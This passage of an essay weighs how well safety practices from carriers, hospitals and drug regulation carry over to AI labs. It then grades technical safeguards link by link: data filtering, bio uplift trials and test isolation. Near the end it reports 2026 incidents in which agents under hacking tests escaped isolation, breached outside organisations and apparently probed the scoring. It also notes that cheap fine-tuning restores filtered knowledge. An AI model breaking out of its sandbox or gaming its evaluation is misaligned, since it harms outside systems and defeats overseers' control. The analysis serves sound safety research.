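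On the carriers, the researchers found a strict hierarchy that loosened when work became intense, with decisions passing to whoever knew most about the problem. Several people listened in on each landing and could catch one another's mistakes. Even the most junior sailors on deck were expected to halt flights if they saw a danger, and were not punished for false alarms. Air traffic controllers gathered round a colleague whose airspace was filling up to watch for things he might miss. At Diablo Canyon, staff worked from thousands of written procedures but kept checking them for errors and revising them.

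Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe turned such observations into advice for managers in general in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001). They listed five principles:

- preoccupation with failure, including treating small lapses as warnings
- reluctance to simplify explanations of what is happening
- sensitivity to operations, meaning close attention to the work as people actually do it
- commitment to resilience, or preparing to contain errors that nobody prevented
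- deference to expertise, whatever the expert's rank

The Berkeley studies can't show that these habits cause the good record, because the researchers chose organisations that already had one. Suppose 90% of organisations running dangerous technology hold frequent drills, whether or not they have accidents. Researchers who visited three safe organisations would then have a 0.9³ ≈ 73% chance of finding drills at all three, even if drills were useless. They would also need to visit comparable organisations with bad records to see whether those drilled less.

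A good record may also be partly luck. An organisation with a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe has a 0.99²⁰ ≈ 82% chance of getting through twenty years without one. The United States had never had an accidental nuclear detonation, but Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) describes a series of close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Minnesota mistook what was probably a bear for an intruder climbing a fence and shot at it. The alarm set off the wrong signal at an airfield in Wisconsin, and pilots prepared to take off in nuclear-armed fighters before an officer stopped them.

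The observations are better evidence about individual links. According to one account, a sailor on the carrier *Carl Vinson* reported losing a tool on deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Officers diverted airborne aircraft to bases on land until somebody found the tool, and the next day they commended him in front of the crew. Such a case shows that people on at least one carrier spoke up, that officers listened, and that flights stopped, but not how many accidents this prevented in a year.

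### Hospitals that adopted the principles

Hospitals began to adopt the principles in the 2000s, often guided by consultants from the nuclear industry. Cincinnati Children's Hospital trained its staff in preventing errors, reviewed the causes of serious events and made managers discuss safety every day. It reported in 2012 that serious safety events, meaning departures from good care that cause a patient more than minor harm, had fallen from 0.9 to 0.3 per 10,000 patient-days (adjusted for outpatient care). The average time between events rose from 19 days to 55.

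Chance is unlikely to explain such a large drop. But, as in the Michigan infection programme, the study had no comparison group, care for children was improving in other ways, and the hospital's own staff decided which events counted. If they gradually became more lenient, the rate would fall without any child being safer. In 2019, reviewers working for the US Department of Veterans Affairs found similar improvements in other programmes that had lasted at least two years, and similar weaknesses in the studies.

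Each hospital also introduced many changes at once. Even if the combination works, nobody can tell from these studies which of the five principles a lab should copy.

### Comparing a carrier with an AI lab

Comparative process tracing works better on a specific practice than on a general principle. The table traces the rule that anyone who sees a danger may stop the work.

| Stage | Aircraft carrier | AI lab |
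|---|---|---|
| Staff know what normal work looks like | Crews launch and land aircraft in much the same way every day | Models, tools and training methods change within months |
| Somebody notices a danger | Everyone knows that a loose tool on deck is dangerous | A strange result may be a danger, a software bug or nothing |
| That person stops the work | Officers expect it and do not punish false alarms | The lab can make the same promise, but a pause may delay a release |
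| Others respond well | Crews have rehearsed fires and crashes many times | Staff have few past disasters to rehearse |
| The pause prevents harm | Aircraft can circle or land elsewhere | Staff can halt a training run, but nobody can recall weights that someone has already copied |

The settings probably differ most in the first two stages. A sailor can compare what he sees with thousands of earlier landings, but an engineer watching a new model has little to compare it with, and her colleagues may disagree about whether its behaviour is odd. This problem can get worse with time. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how NASA's engineers saw damage to rocket seals on several space shuttle flights. Each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable, until a seal failed in 1986 and seven astronauts died. Vaughan called this growing acceptance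 the normalisation of deviance. NASA had a design specification that ruled out such damage, but a lab may have no comparable standard for a trained model, so its engineers may not notice that they have begun to accept behaviour they would once have questioned.

Rehearsal is also harder to carry over. Carrier crews practise for accidents that have happened before, and reactor operators train on simulators of their own plant. If a lab's worst accident would be unlike any seen before, staff can practise some general skills, such as shutting down a system quickly, but they may be practising for the wrong event. Deference to expertise has the same weakness, because there may not yet be an expert on a new kind of model failure.

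Carriers also have support factors that a description of the rule leaves out. They have spare people to watch each landing, and everyone on deck could be hurt in a crash, whereas most of the people a lab's model might harm are outside the building. A lab that lets anyone stop work but gives no one time to look for problems might end up like the hospitals that shortened residents' shifts and left each resident with more patients.

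The third stage is the best candidate for transfer. Whether a junior employee dares to contradict a senior one depends on how people respond to rank and blame, and hardly at all on whether they work with aircraft or software. The Berkeley group saw people speak up in organisations with very different technology. Many of the carriers' sailors were about twenty years old and soon moved on, so the carriers did not depend on long-serving crews. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *The Generalizability Puzzle* makes a similar argument about policies against poverty. It argues that a study in Kenya can sometimes inform a decision in Rwanda, and recommends combining evidence about common human behaviour with detailed knowledge of local institutions.

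Labs also have an advantage over carriers because they can create some kinds of danger cheaply and safely. A lab could secretly alter a test model so that it misbehaves, then record who notices, who reports it and whether anyone halts the work. Suppose staff notice 12 of 20 planted faults, report 9 and stop work for 2. The rule would then be failing mainly at the point of stopping work, where the carriers' experience is most relevant. If staff noticed only 3, a right to stop work could achieve little, and the lab would do better to improve its monitoring first. The exercise covers only the faults its designers can imagine, but a lab would learn from it within weeks whether it had imported a working practice or only the rule.

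## When to adopt a practice before it has been tested

A lab can trace a practice's mechanism, compare itself with the industry that already uses the practice, and plant a few faults to see who reports them, yet still not know whether the practice prevents accidents. Usually it can only estimate the chance that the practice works, at 30% for example, and decide whether that is high enough. A 30% chance would be plenty for a rule that takes each engineer five minutes a week, but far too low for one that occupies half the security team. Two people who agree on the estimate can still disagree about adopting the practice, because they expect different losses if they are wrong.

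### How much evidence an action needs

Austin Bradford Hill, a British statistician who had helped to show that smoking causes lung cancer, discussed how much evidence is needed before acting at the end of a 1965 lecture on telling causes from associations. He thought doctors might restrict a drug for morning sickness on relatively slight evidence, because little harm would follow if their suspicion was wrong. A factory might replace an oil that probably caused cancer on fair evidence. But he wanted very strong evidence before anyone made people burn a fuel they disliked at home, or give up cigarettes, fats and sugar. He added that the incompleteness of science "does not confer upon us a freedom to ignore the knowledge we already have".

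Inductive risk is the danger of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. In 1953 Richard Rudner argued that this risk makes value judgments unavoidable in science. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so scientists have to decide whether it is strong enough to accept one, and how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, people should be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles contains no faulty ones.

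Suppose acting on a false alarm loses 1 unit and ignoring a true alarm loses 9. If p is the probability that the alarm is true, acting has an expected loss of 1 − p and ignoring it has an expected loss of 9p, so acting is better whenever p is above 10%. If both mistakes were equally bad, the threshold would be 50%.

Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject anything, because they can report a probability and let somebody else decide what to do. Rudner had already considered this answer, and objected that a scientist who reports a probability of 30% has accepted the claim that it is 30%, again on incomplete evidence. Heather Douglas later gave a practical example from research on dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers counted different numbers of tumours. In borderline cases they had to risk either overstating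 the danger, which could lead to needless regulation, or understating it, which could leave people exposed. Douglas does not think values can replace evidence, since wanting a chemical to be safe is no reason to believe that it is.

Jeffrey's division of labour is still a useful aim for a lab. If the team that designed a safeguard reports only that it "works", managers cannot tell how confident the team is or how much confidence it considered enough. But the team also has to make judgments like the pathologists'. If an employee hesitates over a fake malicious request, asks a colleague and then approves it, someone must decide whether to count that as a failure. The team can at least decide this before the test and report the rule it used.

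### The dispute over hospital safety practices

In 2002, hospitals argued publicly about how much evidence to require, after AHRQ's *Making Health Care Safer* (2001) rated 79 patient safety practices. Four editors scored each practice on its probable impact and the strength of its evidence. Most of the 11 highest-scoring practices were specific clinical measures, such as preventing blood clots, giving beta blockers around the time of surgery, and using full sterile barriers when inserting central lines. Computerised order entry, in which doctors type prescriptions into a system that can check them for mistakes, was popular with safety experts but appeared only on the list of research priorities.

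The editors knew that their method favoured subjects researchers had already studied. They also pointed out that some feared events, such as surgery on the wrong part of the body, are too rare for outcome data to be much use.

Leape, Berwick and Bates (2002), in *What Practices Will Most Improve Safety?*, called the review "superb and groundbreaking" but worried that some hospitals using it might abandon sensible practices, such as handwashing and marking the site of an operation on the patient's skin, just because nobody had run a controlled trial of them. They thought that sound reasoning and experience, including experience in other industries, could be enough to justify a practice.

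Their best example was the untested improvements in anaesthesia. *The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety*, a chapter of the 2001 review, shows why trials would have been of little help. Over more than a million operations at nine Harvard hospitals, an investigator found 11 major accidents caused solely by anaesthesia. The same chapter describes a randomised trial of pulse oximetry, which measures oxygen in the blood, usually through a clip on the finger. The trial included 20,802 patients and found no difference in hospital deaths. But at the Harvard rate, researchers would have expected

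20,802 × 11 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 0.23

such accidents in the whole trial. They could not have detected the benefit even if pulse oximetry prevented every one.

Some of the review's editors, Shojania, Duncan and McDonald, replied in the same issue of the *Journal of the American Medical Association* with *Safe but sound*. They considered how far hospitals could rely on common sense when a practice uses a lot of resources that the hospital needs for something else. A hospital that buys an expensive prescribing system, for example, may have to hire fewer nurses. An ineffective practice can therefore harm patients even if it has no side effects.

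The review took a position between the two. *Drawing on Safety Practices from Outside Healthcare*, its chapter on methods from aviation and other industries, warns that adopting dozens of promising practices without question could be wasteful and even dangerous. But it also says hospitals have much to learn from those industries, and it recommends the Cold War motto "Trust, but verify".

Andrew Auerbach, Seth Landefeld and Kaveh Shojania took up the argument again in a 2007 article, summarised in UCSF's *Evidence of results is key to improving healthcare* (2007). They argued that the urgency of patient safety doesn't remove the need for evidence, since cancer and AIDS are also urgent and doctors still expect proof that a treatment works before recommending it widely. They also discussed handwashing, which people often cite as too obviously useful to test. Hospitals had tried many ways of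 getting staff to wash their hands more often, but had not established that any of them worked. Clean hands prevent infections, but hospitals can only promote them through measures such as posters, training or better-placed sinks, and each measure needs its own evidence.

Later evidence partly supported both sides. Leape and his colleagues were right that computerised order entry could help, as it did reduce prescribing mistakes. Teryl Nuckols and colleagues pooled studies of it in 2014 and found about half as many preventable injuries from drugs with it as without it, though most of the studies were not randomised. The warning that a plausible practice can do harm also had support. A children's hospital in Pittsburgh had reported in 2005 that the death rate among children transferred there rose from 2.8% to 6.6% after it introduced such a system. Staff could no longer order drugs before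 a child arrived, and typing orders kept them away from the bedside. A children's hospital in Seattle then introduced similar software with more preparation and saw no increase in deaths.

Beta blockers, which the editors had ranked second of all 79 practices, are more embarrassing for those who relied on the ratings. In 2008, a trial of 8,351 surgical patients, called POISE, found that one beta blocker prevented some heart attacks but increased strokes and deaths. Of the patients given the drug, 3.1% died, compared with 2.3% on placebo. The earlier recommendation rested on a few small trials, and an investigation later cast doubt on the integrity of research by the leader of one of them. AHRQ cautions that evidence reviews go out of date and advises readers to check newer research before adopting even the top-rated practices.

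Results for organisational practices have mostly favoured Shojania's side. In 2013, an expert panel strongly recommended adopting surgical checklists immediately, according to NEJM Journal Watch. A year later, the study of 101 hospitals in Ontario found no significant drop in deaths. Schiff and Shojania (2021), in *Looking back on the history of patient safety*, write that two decades of work had produced relatively few clear successes. Computerised prescription warnings had brought mostly modest improvements, partly because doctors saw so many unhelpful ones that they sometimes overrode nearly all of them. These practices were more often useless or only slightly useful than dangerous, so the more common problem is that they use resources that could have gone to something better.

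### A decision rule

Both sides in the hospital dispute could have used the same rule for deciding. Let p be the chance that a practice helps and B the size of the benefit if it does. Let q be the chance that it makes things worse and H the size of that harm. C is the cost, including whatever else the staff could have done with their time. A lab that wants the best result on average should adopt the practice if

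p × B > q × H + C

Suppose a practice has a 30% chance of producing a benefit of 100 units, some chance of causing a harm of 100 units, and otherwise no effect. Its cost is 5 units. The table shows how the decision depends on the chance of harm.

| Chance of harm | Expected benefit | Expected harm plus cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 5 | 25 |
| 10% | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| 26% | 30 | 31 | −1 |
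| 70% | 30 | 75 | −45 |

The break-even chance of harm is 25%, so the lab should adopt the practice if the chance is 10% but not if it is 26%.

An explanation of how a practice is supposed to work provides evidence about p, the chance that it helps, but not about q, the chance that it does harm. If p is 30%, q could be anything from 0% to 70%, so the net value could be anywhere between 25 and −45. More evidence for the intended links may not help much, because the harm could come through an offsetting pathway that the explanation leaves out. People who adopt the practice because it "has a good chance of working" are assuming, without checking, that q is zero.

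Hospitals often lacked this number too. In its 2013 review, AHRQ noted that most researchers who evaluated safety practices had not explicitly looked for harm, and most had not reported costs. For the 2001 review, the editors had deliberately left cost out of their ratings and asked how a hospital leader would grade each practice if resources were not a significant consideration, so a hospital could not use the ranking alone to decide what to adopt. Lewis, Vaithianathan and colleagues (2011), in *Counterheroism, Common Knowledge, and Ergonomics*, proposed an economic framework for estimating the costs and benefits of safety measures, including ones borrowed from aviation.

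A lab can sometimes decide without a good estimate of q if it can limit H, which is often easier than estimating q. In the example, even a 70% chance of harm would be acceptable if the harm was smaller than 25 ÷ 0.7, or about 36 units. Bradford Hill's morning sickness case is like this, because a mistake would have done little damage. A lab might be in a similar position if it adds a practice without removing any other safeguard, limits the time the practice takes, and can stop it at once.

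Very high stakes make the missing number more important. People sometimes argue that because an AI catastrophe would be so terrible, labs should try anything that might help. If B and H are both 10,000 instead of 100 and the cost is still 5, the rule becomes

p − q > 0.0005

When the stakes are this high, the cost of a practice hardly matters, so the lab should adopt it if it is more likely to help than to harm. But a practice that reassures managers enough to release a dangerous model could cause the catastrophe it was meant to prevent. The lab therefore needs some reason to think that the practice is more likely to help than to harm, and a mechanism that explains only the benefit does not provide that reason.

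The rule also makes guesses look more exact than they are. Nobody can distinguish a 25% chance of harm from a 26% chance for a new practice at an AI lab. It's more useful to try several plausible values and see whether the decision changes. If it changes only when q is above 60%, the lab can stop worrying about q. If it changes between 5% and 15%, the lab should first look for offsetting pathways.

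### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

Governments face the same choice when they consider making companies adopt untested practices. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as an evidence dilemma. Debate over it became prominent in 2024 with Senate Bill 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow safety plans. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

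*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects statements from people who wanted more evidence before regulating AI further. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote to Governor Newsom that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. The investor Martin Casado wanted to keep existing rules until researchers understood the marginal risk, meaning the risk AI adds beyond that of other computer systems. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued that estimates of the probability of catastrophe from artificial general intelligence are not meaningful because there is no past data to calibrate them.

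This last objection also applies to the decision rule, since most of its inputs for a catastrophe would be guesses. But a government that waits is guessing too, because it assumes the danger is small enough for waiting to be safe. Missing data are therefore not a general reason for inaction. They are a reason to prefer measures that are easy to reverse, and a reason against measures justified only by a precise estimate of a catastrophe's probability.

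Casper and colleagues argue that the available evidence is biased because companies choose what to disclose, some harms are harder to measure than others, and much AI research depends on industry funding. They compare calls for more evidence with the tactics of tobacco and fossil fuel companies, which emphasised scientific uncertainty to delay regulation. The comparison is a good reason to ask who benefits from delay, but it is less helpful when the evidence is missing. By the mid-1960s, many studies had linked smoking to lung cancer and the tobacco companies were disputing existing data, whereas in 2024 nobody had comparable data on catastrophes caused by AI.

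In their more useful argument, Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. Substantive regulation includes bans on releasing certain models, while process regulation includes duties such as registering a model, which is mostly paperwork. They accept that poor understanding can be a reason to postpone a ban, but they think it is a reason to introduce process rules sooner, because these rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures, including risk assessments by outsiders, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, in February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine, while the United Kingdom and the United States had each fully adopted only one, a government AI institute.

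Under the decision rule, process regulation usually has a low C and a small H, and the information it produces improves later decisions. This argument is persuasive for registration. A duty to document dangers is less certain to help. One reason, which Casper and colleagues themselves describe, is that lawyers advise companies not to write down known hazards because the documents could be used against them in court. A company that has to report every danger it finds may look less hard. Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring tests as well as reports, both of which are on Casper and colleagues' list, but somebody would still have to check how thoroughly companies test.

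The two sides agree more than their slogans suggest. In a 2024 article, Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues asked for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Casper and colleagues called the article's proposed milestones unworkably vague and complained that it did not disclose five authors' ties to companies. Bommasani and colleagues later added a note that several of them had unlisted affiliations. In a longer article in *Science* in 2025, Bommasani and a larger group argued that evidence should inform policy and that policy should also help produce evidence faster, for instance by protecting outside researchers who test models in good faith. Casper and colleagues want much the same. The two sides still disagree mainly about how much evidence would justify restrictive measures, such as forbidding the release of a model.

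After his veto, Newsom commissioned a report from a group led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes. The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, counts simulations, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and the history of other technologies as evidence, as well as observed harm. It points out that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do enormous damage. The report also recommends "trust but verify", the motto the hospital reviewers chose in 2001.

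Their nuclear example concerns whether something is dangerous. It does not help to judge whether a particular safety practice reduces the danger, and much of the public argument confuses the two questions. An article in Transformer, a publication about AI policy, recommends if-then commitments as a compromise. Under such a commitment, a company promises to have certain safeguards in place if its model reaches a certain capability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. No restriction applies until testers find the capability, so the promise appeals to people who disagree about how soon that will happen. But the tests provide evidence only about whether the model has the capability, so a company could detect it perfectly and still respond with a safeguard that does not work.

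### Adopting first and testing afterwards

A lab can also adopt a practice provisionally and keep it only if later tests go well. Suppose that the values in the decision rule cover ten years and are spread evenly over them. With a 30% chance of benefit and a 26% chance of harm, permanent adoption is worth −1. Now suppose that the lab tries the practice for a year, learns for certain whether it helps, and otherwise drops it. The first year is worth −0.1, and there is a 30% chance of nine more years that are together worth 0.9 × (100 − 5) = 85.5. The expected value is

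−0.1 + 0.3 × 85.5 ≈ 25.6

If the lab has only an even chance of dropping a bad practice, this falls to about 12. If the lab never drops a bad practice, it is back to −1. Provisional adoption is therefore worth much more than permanent adoption, but only if the test takes place and somebody acts on the result.

American drug regulation has used this approach since 1992. People with AIDS were dying while companies ran trials long enough to show whether drugs prolonged life, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created accelerated approval. This lets it approve a drug for a serious disease based on the drug's effect on a surrogate outcome that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw the drug if the trial fails. This worked well for HIV, because drugs that reduced the amount of virus in the blood did help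 people live longer.

The record for cancer drugs is weaker. Bishal Gyawali, Spencer Hey and Aaron Kesselheim reviewed 93 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 1992 and 2017. Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival for 19, or 20%. For another 19, the trials had shown only an improvement in the same surrogate that had justified accelerated approval. Ian Liu, Kesselheim and Edward Cliff later examined 46 such approvals from 2013 to 2017, all with more than five years of follow-up. Twenty of these, or 43%, had shown a benefit in survival or quality of life. The FDA had given regular approval to 29, so at least nine received it without showing either benefit.

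Some of the other drugs may still have worked, because some trials were unfinished and longer survival is hard to show if patients in the comparison group switch to the new drug. But the results suggest that experts often cannot confirm a benefit afterwards, even when they consider a surrogate reasonably likely to predict it.

Withdrawal can also take a long time. In 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a hormone injection meant to prevent premature birth. In 2019 a confirmatory trial of about 1,700 women found no benefit, but the manufacturer contested the result, and the FDA did not withdraw the drug until 2023, twelve years after approving it.

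Aducanumab is a well-known example of how mechanistic reasoning can go wrong. The drug removes amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Many researchers believe amyloid helps cause the disease, so removing it should slow the decline in memory and thinking. Its manufacturer, Biogen, ran two large trials with the same design and stopped both in 2019, when an interim analysis suggested they would fail. After analysing additional data, the company reported that patients on the high dose declined 22% more slowly than those on placebo in one trial, but no more slowly in the other.

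In November 2020 the FDA asked its outside advisers whether the favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten said no, one was uncertain, and nobody said yes. In June 2021 the agency approved the drug anyway, using accelerated approval because it reduced plaques. It had not asked the advisers to vote on that basis. Three of them resigned. The drug's benefit was uncertain, and it had a known risk of brain swelling, which about a third of patients on the high dose had developed, usually without symptoms.

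The FDA gave Biogen until 2030 to report a confirmatory trial of aducanumab. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, covered the drug only for patients in clinical trials, and few people took it. In 2024 Biogen stopped selling the drug and ended the confirmatory trial, saying it wanted to use the resources elsewhere, so the trial will not establish whether the drug helped.

The belief behind it may still have been partly right. Lecanemab, another drug that removes amyloid, slowed decline by 27% in a large trial published in 2022, although doctors disagree about whether patients would notice a difference of that size. This success does not justify the earlier approval, because regulators had two trials that measured the outcome they cared about and relied on a surrogate instead when the results conflicted. At the end of 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to require that a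 confirmatory trial be under way before granting accelerated approval.

### What to write down before adopting

A lab that adopts a practice provisionally can avoid most of these problems by recording a few decisions in advance:

1. **The untested links.** The lab should name the steps it is taking on trust, and choose which surrogates to measure before it sees any results. The FDA turned to plaques after the trials had disagreed about memory and thinking.
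2. **The comparison.** Some teams should start later than others, so that the lab can compare them over the same months.
3. **The possible harms.** The lab should list the offsetting pathways it can think of and say how it will look for each. A count of successful refusals would not reveal that employees had begun to keep extra copies of the model.
4. **The result that would end the practice.** This includes the smallest benefit that would justify the time it takes. Without such a figure, supporters can treat any improvement as a success.
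5. **The start of the test.** The people and money for it should be in place when the practice begins, because interest tends to fade once a practice is routine.
6. **The date of the decision, and who makes it.** Someone other than the practice's designer should decide, since the designer has a reputation to protect.

The lab also has to choose what happens if nobody has run the test by the deadline. Ending the practice automatically would stop useless paperwork from accumulating and give the practice's supporters a reason to finish the test. But if the practice may be all that prevents somebody from stealing a dangerous model, removing it because of a missed deadline could be much worse than keeping a useless rule for another year. In that case the practice should continue, and the lab should hold the people responsible for the test to the deadline. The lab has to answer Rudner's question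 about which mistake would be worse separately for each practice.

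## Technical safeguards at AI labs, link by link

Researchers can often test a technical safeguard more directly than an organisational one, because they can run the same model with and without it. But the tests usually cover only some of the steps by which the safeguard is supposed to reduce harm. This is true of removing dangerous knowledge from training data, isolating models from the internet during tests, and reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. The grades for each link follow the EBM+ procedure and range from established to ruled out. They are judgments about published evidence, so someone who had seen a lab's private tests might grade some links differently.

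### Removing dangerous knowledge from training data

A language model learns facts from its training text. If developers remove the text about a dangerous subject, the model should not learn that subject and so cannot give anyone information about it. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Users can delete such a model's content filters, and a little fine-tuning (further training) usually stops it from refusing harmful requests. It should be harder to extract knowledge that the model never learned.

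*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One model saw all the data. For the others, a program flagged every document that contained two or more terms from a list based on biology papers. The strictest filter removed everything flagged, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training. A milder version used a second program in the final phase to check the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

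O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Anyone who always picked the longest answer would score 46% on this benchmark, well above the 25% expected from guessing, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a test in which the model never saw the options side by side, and the filtered models scored about the same as chance. On other subjects, the filtered models did as well as the unfiltered model.

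O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on up to 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The models resisted this fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training.

The researchers mixed deliberately wrong biology into the training data, expecting false information to make the models even safer than ignorance did. The wrong biology added little protection and often raised the models' scores. The researchers suspect that the fake documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess the answers.

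| Link | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The filter finds the dangerous documents | Filters work on public data, but companies publish few details of their own | Arguable |
| A model trained without them lacks the knowledge | Controlled comparisons of models with up to 7 billion parameters | Provisionally established for small models |
| Nobody can cheaply restore the knowledge | Fine-tuning restores it for under $100 if suitable data is available | Arguably false for open-weight models |
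| Nobody can supply the knowledge in another way | Filtered models can use a document that somebody puts in the prompt | Arguably false |
| Fewer people become able to cause harm | One laboratory trial of a related question | Speculative |

Later work suggests that the second link may get stronger as models grow. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. It used medical knowledge as a stand-in because the researchers could not afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, report that this kind of filtering had more effect on larger models. They found the same pattern in their own models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text. As size increased from 8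 million to 3 billion parameters, a model trained without viral proteins improved only 36% as much as an unfiltered one at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. Most of the loss was in one family of viruses, though, and there was hardly any in some others.

Nobody has published a comparable experiment on a frontier model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data that passes a filter, since models can sometimes infer general facts from scattered clues. Filtering might therefore leave a larger model with less knowledge of the excluded material but more ability to infer it.

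The third link looks weaker when retraining is measured in dollars rather than training steps. O'Brien and colleagues' four fine-tuning runs together took about 17 hours on two chips, or about 8.5 chip-hours each. Maiwald and colleagues round this up to 10 chip-hours and estimate the cost at $50. Restoring the lost performance of Maiwald and colleagues' largest protein model cost at most about $80. O'Brien and colleagues had conceded that 10,000 steps is not a lot, and argued that the real obstacle is obtaining good data. Their data came from a project that had cost more than $200,000. The link therefore depends on whether an attacker can find the right documents. It matters less for a company that keeps its weights secret, because outsiders cannot retrain the model as they like.

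An attacker who has the right documents can also put them in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that a second safeguard, which scrambles the model's processing of dangerous topics, prevented filtered models from using such documents. But no combination of safeguards withstood both fine-tuning and documents in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that a person who can find the documents may not need the model's help.

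Filtering can have offsetting pathways too. Two earlier studies removed toxic text from training data and found that the models were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour, perhaps because they had not learned to recognise it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this problem arises when filtering targets behaviour, but not when it targets precise scientific facts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise found that filtering seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. A company might also trust its filter enough to publish weights it would otherwise have kept private, and it cannot recall them if the filter missed something.

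### From a model's knowledge to a person's ability

The last link is the weakest, because a model can answer questions about virology without making anybody better at laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied this in a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory during the summer of 2025. About half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters. The tasks resembled the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

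Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Hong and colleagues had designed the trial assuming that 40.4% of people with models and 18.8% of those without would succeed. With so few successes, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have done anything from reducing the success rate by three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

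Other measurements slightly favoured the models. People with models got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. An analysis that pooled all the tasks, which the researchers had not planned in advance, estimated about a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, again with a wide margin of error. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

The trial is good evidence that scores on written tests can exaggerate practical help. This also affects how to read *Deep Ignorance*, because its filtered models failed a written test. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) also recruited novices, but gave them questions and programming tasks on a computer, so it did not test laboratory work.

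Later models may not give the same result. Most participants' sessions took place before GPT-5 was released, and the models available to them often recommended the wrong genetic sequences and materials. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes. Users may also get better at using models, since 40% of the participants with access to them never uploaded a picture of their work. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case. On the other hand, a real attacker would first have to set up a laboratory, whereas the participants were given a fully equipped one.

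The trial also compared models with no models, whereas a developer deciding whether to filter needs to compare a filtered model with an unfiltered one. A better test of the last link would repeat the trial with both versions of the same model. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, the formula used earlier for lab-years gives

7.84 × (0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868) ÷ 0.066² ≈ 317

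people per group, about four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. Counting the steps that people complete would need fewer. Developers might not have to train a large model twice, either. Maiwald and colleagues describe a technique that confines dangerous knowledge to a small set of parameters, so that deleting them produces the second version.

### Isolating models under test

To test how well a model can hack, testers build a closed set of practice computers for it to attack. A computer with no outside connection cannot be used to break into anyone else's. But a test system usually needs a few connections, such as one to the machines that run the model, so isolation depends on people blocking all the others.

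In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of the agents' hacking ability. METR reported in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

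Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into real systems at three organisations during tests dating back to April. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the company had misconfigured the tests.

The argument for isolation has four main links:

1. **A system with no outside connection cannot reach other people's computers.** This is established, and neither incident contradicts it.
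2. **Staff set up every test as the design requires.** Anthropic's disclosure shows that this is false for at least some tests.
3. **Somebody checks the isolation before the model starts.** This is arguably false, since an adequate check should have caught a misconfigured test.
4. **If a model gets out anyway, somebody notices quickly and stops it.** This failed at OpenAI. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

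Even rare mistakes add up over many tests. Suppose a lab runs 500 tests a year and each has an independent 1% chance of an unintended connection. The chance of at least one such gap is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99%. If an automatic check catches 95% of the gaps before the model starts, the chance falls to about 22%. (These numbers are invented.)

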